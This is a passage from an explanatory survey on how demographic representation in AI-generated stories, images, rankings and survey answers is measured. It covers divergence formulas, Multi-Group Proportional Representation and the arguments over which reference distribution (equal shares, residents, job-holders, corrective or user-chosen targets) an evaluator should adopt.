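One version of the prompt didn't mention demographics. The other told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, without suggesting any values. When the prompt didn't ask for these attributes, the texts rarely stated any except gender. In the median combination, none of the 30 texts gave a usable race, religion or orientation. The distances of 0.508 to 0.606 that Zheng and colleagues report therefore describe what models write when told to choose an identity. The researchers warn against reading these distances as a measure of what the models write by default.

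The language of the prompt also affects the output. In a trial run with one model, women made up 68.4% of the characters when the prompts were in English and 43.2% when the same prompts were in Chinese. Zheng and colleagues therefore used a single English wording for the main test. This makes the models comparable, but their scores depend on that wording as much as on the models themselves.

The overall scores also depend on the weighting. The paper gives race, religion and sexual orientation a third of the weight each, but 131 of the 228 combinations that every model could be scored on concern religion, where the distances are smaller. Weighting all 228 equally lowers the range of overall scores to between 0.459 and 0.542 for the same text.

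### Formulas in use

Fairness discrepancy, the measure that Teo and colleagues give as an example for the last step, is the straight-line (L2) distance from equal shares. With k groups,

fairness discrepancy = √ Σ (pᵢ − 1/k)²

If a classifier labels eight of every ten generated faces male, the discrepancy is 0.42.

Balance scores run the other way, so that higher is better. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, use

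balance = 1 − Σ |pᵢ − 1/k| / (2(1 − 1/k))

which is 1 when all groups are equally frequent and 0 when only one group appears. It is total variation distance from equal shares, divided by its largest possible value and subtracted from 1. Fu and colleagues use it to test a method that removes demographic information from a prompt's numerical representation before the generator draws the picture.

They also apply it to ten groups that combine gender and ethnicity, generating twelve pictures per prompt. Twelve faces don't divide evenly among ten groups, so if each picture shows one person and each prompt is scored separately, the best possible score is 0.85. A score that seems well below perfect may therefore be the best that twelve pictures allow.

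Neither formula can express a target other than equal shares. *Who Defines Fairness?* instead uses the squared distance from the shares the user declares, and calls it alignment error. The target and the labels have to use the same categories. In that paper, a user can ask for the racial make-up of American doctors, but the evaluation measures skin tone, so it reports the squared error only for targets stated as skin tones. Like the other divergences, squared error doesn't show which groups are over-represented. EntiGen, an earlier method that adds demographic wording to prompts, had an error of 0.305 for high-status jobs. The uncorrected model drew mostly light-skinned people for these jobs, but with EntiGen 77.9% of the people were dark-skinned, while the target was a third for each of three skin-tone bands.

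*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores generated text against two declared targets: real-world statistics and an even split. The mix of genders that its models linked to occupations was closer to the real-world statistics than to an even split.

Zheng and colleagues use JS divergence with base-2 logarithms, computed only over the outputs they could label. This table applies all four formulas to lopsided results, with equal shares as the reference throughout:

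| Score | Two groups, split 80/20 | Two groups, only one appears | Five groups, only one appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness discrepancy | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Balance score | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| JS divergence, base 2 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

Only the balance score is the same in the two cases where a single group appears. The other three scores rise with the number of groups, so a score for race will tend to look worse than one for gender even when both results are as lopsided as possible.

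### Outputs without a label

In Zheng and colleagues' main test, texts without a usable label usually still gave a label, because the prompt required one. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, stated a race or ethnicity in all its texts, but in 28.7% of them the label matched none of the census categories for that country, compared with 1.4% for Qwen3.7-Max. The two models' scores for race are therefore based on quite different fractions of their output.

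Zheng and colleagues tested how much the unlabelled outputs could matter by assigning them to categories so that each model's score was as low as possible, and then as high as possible. Claude Sonnet 5's overall distance, 0.597 on this set of combinations, could range from 0.499 to 0.609. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the closest to the target at 0.513, could range from 0.470 to 0.522. The ranges overlap, so the missing labels could in principle reverse the order of the two models, although these are extreme assumptions. Readers can't tell this from the scores alone, so the rate of usable outputs has to appear beside them.

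One alternative is to make "unlabelled" its own category with a target of zero. When Zheng and colleagues did this, the overall scores rose by at most about 0.01. But the method counts an unusual word for someone's ethnicity as a departure from the target, which seems wrong when the problem may be the census categories.

*Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), which tests generated weather reports against ten cities' real weather, excluded 162 of 3,000 reports from a plain prompt because they lacked a full set of labels. To keep KL finite when a category is empty, it averages each distribution with a uniform one before comparing them, which halves the difference between them in every category. If a model produced only one of two equally common categories, KL with the reference first would be infinite without this step and 0.21 bits with it. The paper skips this step for its JS figures, so its KL and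 JS columns don't describe quite the same distributions.

### Multi-Group Proportional Representation

All the scores so far need a list of groups, and that list grows too long when attributes are combined. Twenty yes-or-no attributes make over a million intersectional groups, far more than the pictures in any test, so nearly every group would have a count of zero. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Verdun and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way around this for image search, and *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to image generators.

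Multi-Group Proportional Representation, or MPR, starts from functions that turn a picture into a number. One function might give +1 to a picture of an older woman and −1 to any other. The evaluator chooses a class C of such functions, averages each function over the outputs and over a reference population, and reports the largest gap:

MPR = max over c in C of | average of c over outputs − average of c over reference |

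Strictly, the score is a supremum, since the class of functions may be infinite. A score of zero means that every function in the class has the same average on the outputs as on the reference.

Suppose a generator draws only older men and younger women, in equal numbers, while the reference has a quarter of its people in each combination of age and gender. Half the pictures show women and half show older people, so age and gender each match the reference when checked separately. Now take a function that assigns +1 to older men and younger women and −1 to everyone else. Its average is 1 over the pictures and 0 over the reference. MPR is 1 if the class contains this function, but 0 if the class contains only functions of a single attribute.

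The class therefore determines which imbalances count. Jung and colleagues work out two cases. The first is decision trees that apply ℓ yes-or-no tests to a picture and then output +1 or −1. For these trees, MPR is exactly twice the largest total variation distance over any ℓ of the attributes, because the best tree gives +1 to every combination that is too common and −1 to every combination that is too rare, which adds up all the absolute gaps. When ℓ equals the number of attributes, MPR is twice the total variation distance over all the intersectional groups.

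The second case is linear functions, which take a weighted sum of the attributes. If the weight vector has length at most 1, MPR is the straight-line distance between the average attributes of the outputs and those of the reference. This takes little computation for any number of attributes, but it would miss the older men and younger women unless the evaluator added an attribute combining age and gender.

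Limiting trees to three questions lets MPR handle many groups. With twenty attributes, there are 1,140 sets of three attributes with eight combinations each, and each combination is common enough to estimate from a reasonable sample. However, the score does not detect skew that appears only when four or more attributes combine.

Oesterling and colleagues' results show the limits of using a simple class of functions. They retrieved 50 photographs for each of ten queries about occupations. Ordinary similarity search returned 67.8% men, and Indian men made up 21.2% of the results, compared with 2.8% for Indian women. Their method, which picks the most relevant pictures subject to a cap on MPR, returned exactly half men and half women, with a fifth of the pictures from each of five racial categories. Yet the shares of individual combinations, such as Asian women, still ranged on average from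 7% to 13%, rather than an even 10%. This unevenness is to be expected with linear functions, which they used in their main experiments.

The reference is usually a sample as well, often FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. Any bias in that collection also biases the score. More flexible classes of functions need larger samples. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 (a standard measure of flexibility), Oesterling and colleagues' bound requires over 32,000 reference items to keep the error within 0.1, though they describe the bound as conservative.

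### What MPR found in image generators

Jung and colleagues generated 1,000 portraits for each description and compared them with FairFace, using classifiers to label gender, age (under or over 40) and race. This table gives the MPR for four of the six traits they tested, first with one-question trees and then with three-question trees:

| Model | Attractive | Poor | Terrorist | Thug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
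| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.53, 0.55 | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.81, 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.79 | 0.47, 0.60 |
| SDXL | 0.73, 0.77 | 0.53, 0.56 | 0.47, 0.79 | 0.72, 0.80 |

The second figure can never be lower than the first, because the larger class contains all the functions of the smaller one, so the size of the increase is more informative. For "attractive", a single question accounts for nearly all of the skew, and in the two later models that question is whether the person is White. For "terrorist", SDXL's score rises from 0.47 to 0.79 when the tree can combine questions about being male, Indian and Middle Eastern. The questions are an advantage over a divergence alone because they identify the attributes involved in the skew.

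Four newer generators did no better overall. (The results for two of them, Stable Cascade and PixArt-Σ, are identical for four of the six traits even though their trees contained different questions, so there may be a copying error.) All of these are older open models, so their scores are weak evidence about the best image generators of late 2026.

A separate test compared generated images with disability statistics from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, using software that answers questions about pictures to detect wheelchairs. For a prompt about a person with a disability, the scores were 0.50 to 0.55 when the software answered one question and 0.54 to 0.61 when it answered two. The generators overrepresented wheelchair users relative to people with other disabilities.

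The choice of reference could also change how fair a model appeared. Jung and colleagues requested images of a programmer of ENIAC, an early electronic computer whose programmers were women. Measured against an even split of men and women, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.40 and a corrected version, Fair Diffusion, scored 0.03. Measured against the top 100 results from Google Images, most of which showed women, they scored 0.69 and 0.32. Fair Diffusion was therefore close to the even split but still far from the Google results. Those results come from a ranking system, though, not a historical record.

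These figures are hard to convert into percentages of people because Jung and colleagues define some functions with values of 0 and 1 and others with values of −1 and +1. Using −1 and +1 doubles the score, so a gender score of 0.40 could mean a gap of 40 percentage points or 20.

They then used MPR to retrain Stable Diffusion 1.4. When they corrected only the worst function at each step, the model improved on gender but lost those gains once training shifted to race. They therefore stored recent worst functions and reduced the gaps on all of them together. The scores below are averages over several occupations. Some exceed 1, so they can't be on the same scale as the trait scores above.

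| Method | Gender | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| EntiGen | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| UCE | 0.80 | 1.56 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Retraining with MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Fair Diffusion removed over three-quarters of the gender gap but less than a third of the combined gap. This shows the risk of judging a correction by one attribute, although Jung and colleagues had set up EntiGen, UCE and Fair Diffusion to correct only gender. ITI-GEN, which addressed all three attributes, is a closer comparison for MPR. Retraining with MPR still did better, though on the score it was trained to improve, and the pictures matched their prompts almost as well as the original model's (0.30 against 0.31).

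### Comparing a model's opinions with a population's

The same approach can score opinions. The categories are the possible answers to a survey question, and the reference is the distribution of real people's answers. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 study of Asian public opinion, weights each respondent so that the reference reflects the whole population surveyed.

Researchers can get a distribution from a model in several ways. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) follows a 2023 method by Santurkar and colleagues, which treats the probabilities the model gives to the answer options as shares. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) queries the model 100 times and counts the answers. Both use personas, which are instructions to answer as a member of some group. Each group has its own reference, so a model should answer differently for different groups where those groups actually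 disagree.

Answers such as "strongly agree" and "agree" have an order, so researchers often use the normalised Wasserstein distance. Suppose half the population answers 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and half answers 10. A model that splits its answers between 2 and 9 has a distance of 0.11, and one that splits them between 5 and 6 has a distance of 0.44, although the average answer is 5.5 in all three cases. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) therefore reports the gap in averages, the gap in spread, and the Wasserstein distance for each demographic group.

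Refusals pose a similar problem to unlabelled texts, because "refused" has no place on a scale from agreement to disagreement. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports JS distance with refusals as an extra category, Wasserstein distance to account for the order of the answers, and the average of the two.

Some of the resulting distance may not come from the model. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) provides a baseline by splitting its human respondents into random halves. On a questionnaire about belief in a just world, the two halves were 0.05 apart. The distance between models and people averaged 0.19, but 95% of the set-ups the study tried fell between 0.04 and 0.36. Depending on the set-up, a researcher could report that models match people about as well as people match each other, or that models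 and people are about seven times as far apart.

The form of the question also makes a large difference. In some of the comparisons in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), the JS divergence from survey data was 0.056 to 0.090 when models gave single answers, and 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated the whole distribution. The same models predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple baseline. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found a similar gap using total variation distance and questions from the Pew Research Center. Its models described the spread of American opinion better than they reproduced it through 100 personas, and matching the personas to the survey's respondents didn't help. People who ask a chatbot for its view normally get a single answer, so a model that describes a distribution well may not give them answers that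 follow it.

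## Arguments over which distribution to expect

When Zheng and colleagues had six language models invent American chief executives, 77% to 100% of the invented executives were women, depending on the model. They list three possible comparisons: women's share of actual chief executives (33.0%), women's share of residents (49.8%), and equal shares for the two gender categories (50.0%). An evaluator could also decline to set any target.

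All six models are above all three figures, so here the choice of figure changes the size of the excess but not its direction. The choice would matter more for a model whose chief executives were 40% women, which would have 7 points too many women compared with the people who hold the job and 10 too few compared with residents. For gender, the population share (49.8%) and an equal share (50.0%) are nearly the same, but for race and religion the two are very far apart.

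### Equal shares

The best argument for equal shares is that they don't depend on history. The evaluator needs no census and doesn't have to decide which past advantages to carry over. Equal shares also make a small group as visible as a large one, and they are a natural fallback when no relevant statistics exist. *Who Defines Fairness?* uses them for prompts such as "a smiling person", giving each of six skin types about 16.7%.

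The main objection to equal shares is that the result depends on how the categories are divided. Zheng and colleagues use seven religious categories for the United States: Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish, other religions and unaffiliated. Equal shares give each category 14.3%. If the evaluator splits Christians into Catholics and other Christians, there are eight categories with 12.5% each, so the target for Christians as a whole rises from 14.3% to 25% and the target for every other category falls. A target based on population would keep Christians at 64.0%, because the split doesn't change their total share of residents.

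National statistics already differ in this way. This table shows what equal shares would give the largest group in each of the five places where Zheng and colleagues scored race or ethnicity, using each place's own census categories:

| Place | Number of categories | Largest group | Share of residents | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 13 | Not a visible minority | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| United States | 8 | White, not Hispanic | 57.8% | 12.5% |
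| England and Wales | 5 | White | 81.7% | 20.0% |
| Brazil | 5 | Parda (mixed) | 45.4% | 20.0% |
| South Africa | 4 | Black African | 81.7% | 25.0% |

The largest group in England and Wales would get over two and a half times the share of the largest group in Canada, because the Canadian census lists Koreans, Japanese, Filipinos and several other groups separately.

Giving each category an equal share also gives individual people unequal weight. Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders are 0.19% of US residents, but equal shares would give them 12.5%, the same as White Americans. Each Pacific Islander would then count about 300 times as much as each White American.

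A list of categories can easily split one by accident. In 2023 ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them to DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?* reproduces an instruction to "Use all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". Its six examples include both "Caucasian" and "White". If ChatGPT had chosen with equal probability from only those six, a third of the people would have been white on average, compared with a fifth if the list had included just one of the two terms. Under the same message, choices should also be "grounded in reality", which suggests actual shares rather than equal ones. Willison (2023) quotes a version in *Now add a walrus* that contains the line about reality but not the one about equal probability.

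### Residents, job-holders and qualified people

Giving each resident equal weight, instead of each category, produces population shares. A group's total weight then stays the same however finely the evaluator divides the group. But very small groups almost disappear: with US population shares, about one character in 500 would be a Pacific Islander, so a set of 30 stories would usually contain none. Evaluators can also use a population other than residents. Zheng and colleagues list citizens, the intended audience, a language community and the people exposed to a deployed system, each suited to a different use.

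The argument for matching current job-holders is accuracy. Someone who generates characters to simulate a workforce, or to learn who runs American companies, would be misled if half the chief executives were women. But the 33.0% figure reflects how people were hired and promoted, including any discrimination, and a model that matches it reproduces that outcome.

The share of chief executives who are women also changes over time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *39 percent of managers in 2015 were women* (2016) puts it at 27.9% in 2015. A model that consistently made 30% of its chief executives women would have shown slightly too many in 2015 and slightly too few ten years later. The share also depends on how the occupation is defined. Data USA's *Chief executives & legislators* combines the two occupations and gives 29.6% for 2024.

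A skewed model can also look accurate when the workforce is skewed in the same direction. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares generated pictures with US census data for particular surnames, places and jobs, and acknowledges that this assumes the census figures are the desired distribution. Imagen-4 Fast, a Google image generator, matched the data best where the census share of Black people was low, for example for "person who works as an information systems manager". It fell short of the census figure for every prompt where that share was above 5%.

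A middle position is to use the people who could do the job as the reference. This removes discrimination in the final appointment from the reference but keeps real differences in training and experience. Meta uses a related reference for some adverts, comparing the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it. It is hard to decide who belongs in the pool. A pool of everyone in a management occupation would have been 39% women in 2015, 11 points above women's share of chief executives. A pool of business graduates or of board members would give other figures. Each requirement for entering the pool also brings in any barriers people faced in meeting it, and requiring experience as a chief executive would make the pool the same as the past workforce.

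### Training data, corrections and floors

The distribution in a model's training data is useful for diagnosis. If women were 30% of the chief executives in the training text and 10% of those in the output, the model would have made the imbalance worse, which a comparison with residents could not show. The training distribution is much harder to defend as a target. Zheng and colleagues point out that a record of how the media have portrayed a population differs from a record of who belongs to it. A model that matched the media record would reproduce past portrayals, including their omissions.

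A corrective target deliberately departs from population shares to make up for such a history. Zheng and colleagues write one simple form of it as

target share of group a = (ωₐ × population share of a) / Σ (ω × population share, for every group)

where ω is the weight given to each group. With equal weights this returns the population shares. Doubling the weight of women raises their target among US chief executives from 49.8% to 66.5%. To make 77% exactly right, women would need about 3.4 times the weight of men, and no finite weight yields 100%. So a corrective target could defend the lowest of the six results, but somebody would have to defend the 3.4.

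The main objection to corrective targets is that wanting more women, or more people from minorities, doesn't determine a number. The evaluator has to specify which groups get more, how much more, and why, and which groups get less. A small group also isn't necessarily disadvantaged, since small groups can be powerful and large ones excluded. A good score shows only that the outputs match the target. If a group is 10% of the population and 30% of the characters, the model may be applying the correction or may be overproducing that group everywhere, and the characters may still have stereotyped roles.

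A minimum floor is less demanding. It keeps small groups from disappearing and leaves the rest of the distribution open. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega, 2023) mentions a similar real-world policy, the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview minority candidates for senior coaching jobs. But a floor alone doesn't define a distribution from which to measure divergence. If each of the eight US racial categories must have at least 5% of the characters, the evaluator still needs a rule for the other 60%. Dividing that 60% by population would bring White Americans to 39.7% and Pacific Islanders to 5.1%. Without such a rule, many distributions pass equally well, and the evaluator can report only which groups fall short and by how much.

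### Targets chosen by users

*Who Defines Fairness?* lets whoever requests the pictures choose the expected distribution. The user can ask for equal shares, shares that match national or worldwide statistics, or any other distribution. This makes sense because users usually know what the pictures are for. A company illustrating the history of its board may reasonably want a different mix of chief executives from one illustrating a recruitment brochure.

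The people in the pictures and those who will see them have no say in the target. The paper acknowledges that users can choose biased targets and doesn't try to determine which target is correct. Many users will probably not choose one, so the default will apply. In the paper's experiments, the default was worldwide statistics where available and equal shares otherwise.

The user also doesn't see every choice. A language model looks up the statistics and reports its sources and a confidence score. When the prompt is "a doctor" and the figures are American, it may return the demographics of US doctors. In the paper's example, 5.8% of doctors are Black, compared with about 12% of US residents. A user who wanted the pictures to reflect the country's population could therefore get pictures that reflect the current medical workforce, unless they checked the log.

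Some evidence suggests that the framing of a question changes how language models compare groups. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) collected a descriptive and a normative verdict on each of 697 scenarios. In 36% of them, Qwen3-32B treated the groups equally in one verdict and differently in the other. It distinguished between groups only in the descriptive verdict in 21% of scenarios, as one might hope, but only in the normative verdict in 15%. This evidence is indirect because the scenarios didn't ask for target distributions, but it is a reason not to let a language model decide silently whether a user wants a description or an ideal.

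### Four commitments and two premises

Zheng and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to make four commitments before using any distribution as a target. For the chief executives, theirs are:

1. **The object and its use.** The outputs distribute the possibility of being depicted as a chief executive. The purpose is to represent the present-day public, and each generated main character counts once.
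2. **Whose representation counts.** The residents of the United States do, because the prompt sets the character in that society.
3. **How to divide the shares.** Each resident has the same weight, since nobody has defended a reason for giving some residents more than others.
4. **Which numbers to use.** United Nations population estimates stand in for that public, which gives the target of 49.8% women.

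The order matters because good census data can't correct a poor answer to the question of whose representation counts. Answering that question still leaves each group's share to be set. An evaluator who gets stuck at one step should stop there. Zheng and colleagues stopped at the last step for many combinations of place and attribute, because they found usable figures for race in only five of their twelve places and for sexual orientation in six. Even for gender they used a proxy, comparing the gender of characters in a text with the sex recorded in population statistics.

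The score measures only how far the outputs are from a target distribution. Calling that distance unfairness assumes that the score is close to the distance from the right target, and that unfairness in this setting means distance from that target. Someone who cares mainly about guaranteeing each group a minimum share, or about recurring stereotypes, would reject the second assumption.

Larger samples reduce only the sampling error, which was already small. Even the lowest overall score on AP-Bench, the benchmark from the same paper, was over 15 times what sampling error would plausibly produce. No sample can show that the target was right. If several targets are still defensible after scrutiny, Zheng and colleagues suggest reporting the spread of scores across them. For the model with 77% women, keeping both residents and job-holders as targets would mean reporting an excess of 27 to 44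 points.

### Residents or job-holders

Zheng and colleagues prefer residents as the reference because they read "in the United States" as identifying the people whom the characters represent, and "chief executive" as describing only what the character does. On this reading, treating some of those people as incompatible with the role would need a justification. The make-up of the present workforce doesn't justify it, because it combines the effects of upbringing, schooling, measurement and hiring, and the totals don't separate the fair influences from the unfair ones. Zheng and colleagues would accept job-holders as the reference for a workforce simulation or a historical reconstruction, where the stated purpose is to match the workforce.

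The case against using job-holders by default is convincing. A story can describe a chief executive's work accurately whatever the character's gender, and a correct employment statistic doesn't show that fiction ought to match it. The case for using residents is weaker. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's wording doesn't require their reading and that they adopt it as a premise. Someone who reads the prompt as a request for a typical American chief executive could adopt the opposite premise with about as much support. They also concede that history shapes the resident population too, because borders and migration determine who lives in a country.

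Their rule also gives every job in a country the same target, which would be badly wrong for some jobs they didn't test. If American rabbis had to match the US population, fewer than 2% of them would be Jewish. The framework can allow an exception here, because the definition of the role gives a reason for unequal weights, but the example shows that a role can sometimes determine whose representation counts. Age raises a milder version of the problem, because the US figures for gender and race include children, while the people who run companies are adults. Other prompts select a population more directly. For "person with the last name Chen", one of the prompts in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, people named Chen are a more sensible reference than all residents.

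The effect of choosing one reference distribution over another depends on the job. Zheng and colleagues took US stories written without demographic instructions and compared the characters' gender with that of residents and of job-holders. Averaged over six jobs, each model's JS divergence was only 0.03 to 0.06 higher against job-holders than against residents, but for individual jobs the score changed by 0.14 to 0.17 on average. These changes partly cancel in the six-job average because a model that makes all its nurses and engineers women, for example, is close to the nursing workforce but far from the engineering one.

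The resident population seems a reasonable default for stories and illustrations with no factual purpose. It is a poor default where people will take the output as information about the world, as with the wartime German soldiers whom Google's Gemini drew as people of colour in 2024.

### Relevance as a stand-in for merit

One argument for merit-proportional exposure is that a job site ranks real applicants, some of whom may have a better claim to attention than others. This approach bases the expected distribution on the relevant items, which keeps the results useful to searchers. The argument depends on relevance being a good measure of merit.

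Balagopalan and colleagues doubt that relevance is generally a good measure of what people deserve. They suspect that researchers, who developed relevance to put useful results first, adopted it for this purpose mainly because it was convenient. It is also unclear whose benefit relevance should reflect. On a job site, job seekers gain when the employers who see them are likely to hire them, employers gain from seeing qualified people who will stay, and the site may want visitors to spend longer on the page.

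Balagopalan and colleagues propose five criteria for relevance scores that guide fair exposure: credibility, consistency, stability, comparability and availability. For instance, relevance scores used in place of merit should rank people in the same order as merit would, and they shouldn't be so noisy that the fairness measurement becomes arbitrary. In simulations, they found that relevance inferred from clicks, a common method on large sites, can fail on comparability and availability.

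Merit-proportional exposure depends on the size of the relevance scores, so it needs scores that are comparable between people, while sorting needs only their order. In the click model that Singh and Joachims use, the chance of a click is the chance of looking times relevance. Suppose 6% of searchers click on an applicant's profile, and the site estimates that 20% look at that rank. The applicant's relevance is then 0.30. If only 10% really look, it should be 0.60, and the applicant deserves twice as much exposure under a merit-proportional rule, even though the error may leave the order of the applicants unchanged. An applicant whom the site never shows near the top gets few clicks or none, so there may be no reliable score at all.

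Correcting for position doesn't remove prejudice among the people who click. For the six applicants, relevance (the share of employers who find a person suitable) averages 0.79 for the men and 0.76 for the women. If the two groups are equally able, four in a hundred employers rejecting every woman would explain the whole difference. The merit-proportional reference would be 51/49 instead of 50/50, which is a small error. If 30 in a hundred employers rejected every woman, the women's average would fall to 0.55 and the reference would become 59/41. A site that matched this reference exactly would get a perfect fairness score while reproducing the employers' prejudice.

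Relevance is a safer stand-in for merit when it concerns a topic, such as whether an article is about jazz, and when assessors judge items regardless of whether the system has already ranked them highly. It is least safe when inferred from earlier clicks, hires or promotions. Even correct judgements about topic can carry past disadvantage into the reference distribution if few people wrote articles about some groups.

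### The TREC compromise

TREC's fair-ranking organisers faced this problem in 2021 and 2022, when they asked research teams to build searches for volunteer Wikipedia editors looking for articles to improve. Editors are more likely to improve an article near the top of the list, so exposure affects which people and places Wikipedia covers well.

Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues (2023) explain in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* why they rejected the two obvious targets. Matching each group's current share of Wikipedia would reward systems for reproducing its biases. Giving every group equal exposure would ignore real differences in relevance, since some topics do concern certain regions more than others. Ideally they would have used the distribution in a world without these biases, but there are no good data on what it would be. They therefore took an average:

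target = ½ × (distribution among relevant articles + world distribution)

The world distribution is each region's share of the world's population for location, and equal shares for gender. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) reports that the track kept this approach in 2022.

Suppose 10% of the relevant articles concern a region where 60% of the world's people live. The target for that region is the average of the two, 35%. A list that gives the region 10% of the exposure, matching the relevant articles, and a list that gives it 60%, matching the world population, are both 25 points from the target, so their total variation distances are equal. But the organisers used JS divergence for single rankings. With two groups, the region and everywhere else, JS divergence is 0.068 for the first list and 0.046 for the second. The formula therefore favours the world distribution in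 this example, even though the target weights both distributions equally.

The world distribution can't fully determine the target, because many articles have no associated gender or location and population figures don't show how many of these a fair list should contain. In the task with repeated rankings, Ekstrand and colleagues set the proportion of such articles to match that among the relevant articles, and applied the average only to known attributes. In the single-ranking task, they ignored articles with both attributes unknown.

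The other half of the target depends on relevance labels, which for the 2022 training queries came from the lists that Wikipedia's volunteer projects keep of their own articles. Ekstrand and colleagues consider nearly all of these lists incomplete. If volunteers have missed more articles about some regions than others, the target is too low for those regions. The world distribution offsets only part of this error because it makes up only half of the target.

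Averaging meant that every team could be scored against the same target, and that a system couldn't get full marks for fairness by copying Wikipedia's current coverage. The organisers also multiplied the single-ranking fairness score by a measure of relevance, so a list filled with irrelevant articles about neglected regions would score poorly.

Giving each principle half the weight didn't settle which one is right or justify weighting them equally. When the two disagree, a list that exactly matches the combined target satisfies neither. Zheng and colleagues' framework requires a defended rule for combining two references but does not provide one. The choice of weights can also change how systems compare. When they moved their target a fifth of the way from population shares to equal shares, Llama 4 Maverick overtook Kimi K3, and Qwen3.7-Max overtook Claude Sonnet 5, although the generated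 texts had not changed. All six models scored best against a mixture with about 60% to 70% equal shares, so an evaluator free to choose the weights could make every one of them look fairer.

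## Proofs that some definitions conflict

Different weights in TREC's combined target would have moved it closer to one of its two distributions and further from the other. No choice of weights could match both, and a short argument shows how large the miss has to be. Any true metric obeys the triangle inequality, so for an output p and two references r and s,

d(p, r) + d(p, s) ≥ d(r, s)

The output's distances from the two references add up to at least the distance between the references, so the larger of the output's two distances is at least half the distance between the references.

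Suppose a site ranks two groups of equal size, with an average relevance of 0.8 in one and 0.4 in the other. Demographic parity of exposure requires a 50/50 split, and merit-proportional exposure requires 67/33. The total variation distance between these is 0.167, so every ranking is at least 0.083 from one of them. A split of roughly 58/42 is 0.083 from each. An auditor who tolerates a distance of 0.10 would pass that ranking under either rule, but at a tolerance of 0.05 every ranking would fail at least one of them.

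The bound also helps to show how much of a bad score comes from the system and how much from the choice of reference. Women are 33.0% of American chief executives and 49.8% of residents, so a model could stay within 8.4 points of both figures. The language model whose chief executives were 77% women missed both by far more than that, so disagreement about the reference explains little of its bad score. By contrast, the six-applicant list A A A B B B is 14.5 points from 50/50 and 15.5 points from 80/20, which adds up to exactly the 30 points between those references. Reordering the list could therefore reduce one gap only by increasing the other.

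This argument works only for metrics, such as the square root of JS divergence, which puts the 58/42 split about 0.072 from each reference and the references 0.144 apart. KL divergence is not a metric. The split's KL divergences from the two references add up to 0.042 bits, although the references themselves are 0.082 or 0.085 bits apart, depending on which comes first. JS divergence without the square root has the same problem, because the split's two divergences add up to 0.010 while the references are 0.021 apart. KL and JS divergence both grow roughly with the square of the gap between distributions, so they make a compromise look better than total variation does, but neither can be zero for both references at once.

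### Errors in reconstructed images

PULSE, a program that produces sharp faces from blurred ones, turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp image of a white man. The case led Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, to ask what fairness means for such programs. The person in a blurred photograph is real, unlike a nurse invented by an image generator, so a single output can put someone in the wrong group.

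A program that always picks the most likely answer makes most of its errors on minorities. Suppose four in five animals are dogs, and the most cat-like blurred image is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The odds of a dog against a cat for that image are 0.8 × 1 to 0.2 × 2, or 2 to 1. Every blurred image is therefore at least two-thirds likely to be a dog, so the program never draws a cat.

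Jalal and colleagues compare two rules for sharing out the errors:

- **Equal error rates:** the chance that a picture comes out in its own group is the same for every group. (They call this representation demographic parity, but it is a different demand from demographic parity of exposure.)
- **Proportional representation:** each group's share of the reconstructions equals its share of the originals.

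No program that restores blurred pictures can both get every group right at the same rate and match each group's share of the originals if one group is a majority and the blurring can make it look like another group. The proof is by counting. If 80% of the originals are dogs, the rest are cats, and the program gets 90% of each species right, then dogs restored as dogs make up 72% of the outputs and cats restored as dogs add 2%, for a total of 74% instead of 80%. The majority loses more pictures through its own errors than it gains from errors on other groups, because those groups make up less than half of the originals. The same happens at any shared success rate below 100%. Without a majority, for instance with groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, the errors can balance.

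Equal error rates under one grouping can also conflict with equal error rates under another. Suppose a program puts 80% of faces from each of three groups, White, South Asian and East Asian, in the right group, and mistakes another 10% of each Asian subgroup for the other. The error rates are equal across the three groups. But if the evaluator treats Asian people as one group, confusing the subgroups no longer counts as an error, and the program gets 90% of Asian faces right but only 80% of White faces. The rates can match under both groupings only if the program never confuses the two subgroups. Jalal and colleagues extend this to all possible groupings. For any two images that a program confuses, someone can define a group that contains both and then split it into subgroups that separate them, so only a program that makes no errors has equal error rates under every grouping.

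### Sampling from the posterior

Jalal and colleagues instead apply proportional representation to each blurred picture separately, which they call conditional proportional representation. If 70% of the people whose photographs would blur into a given picture are women, the program should return a woman 70% of the time. A program can achieve this by posterior sampling, which means drawing at random from the originals that could have produced the blur, in proportion to how likely each is.

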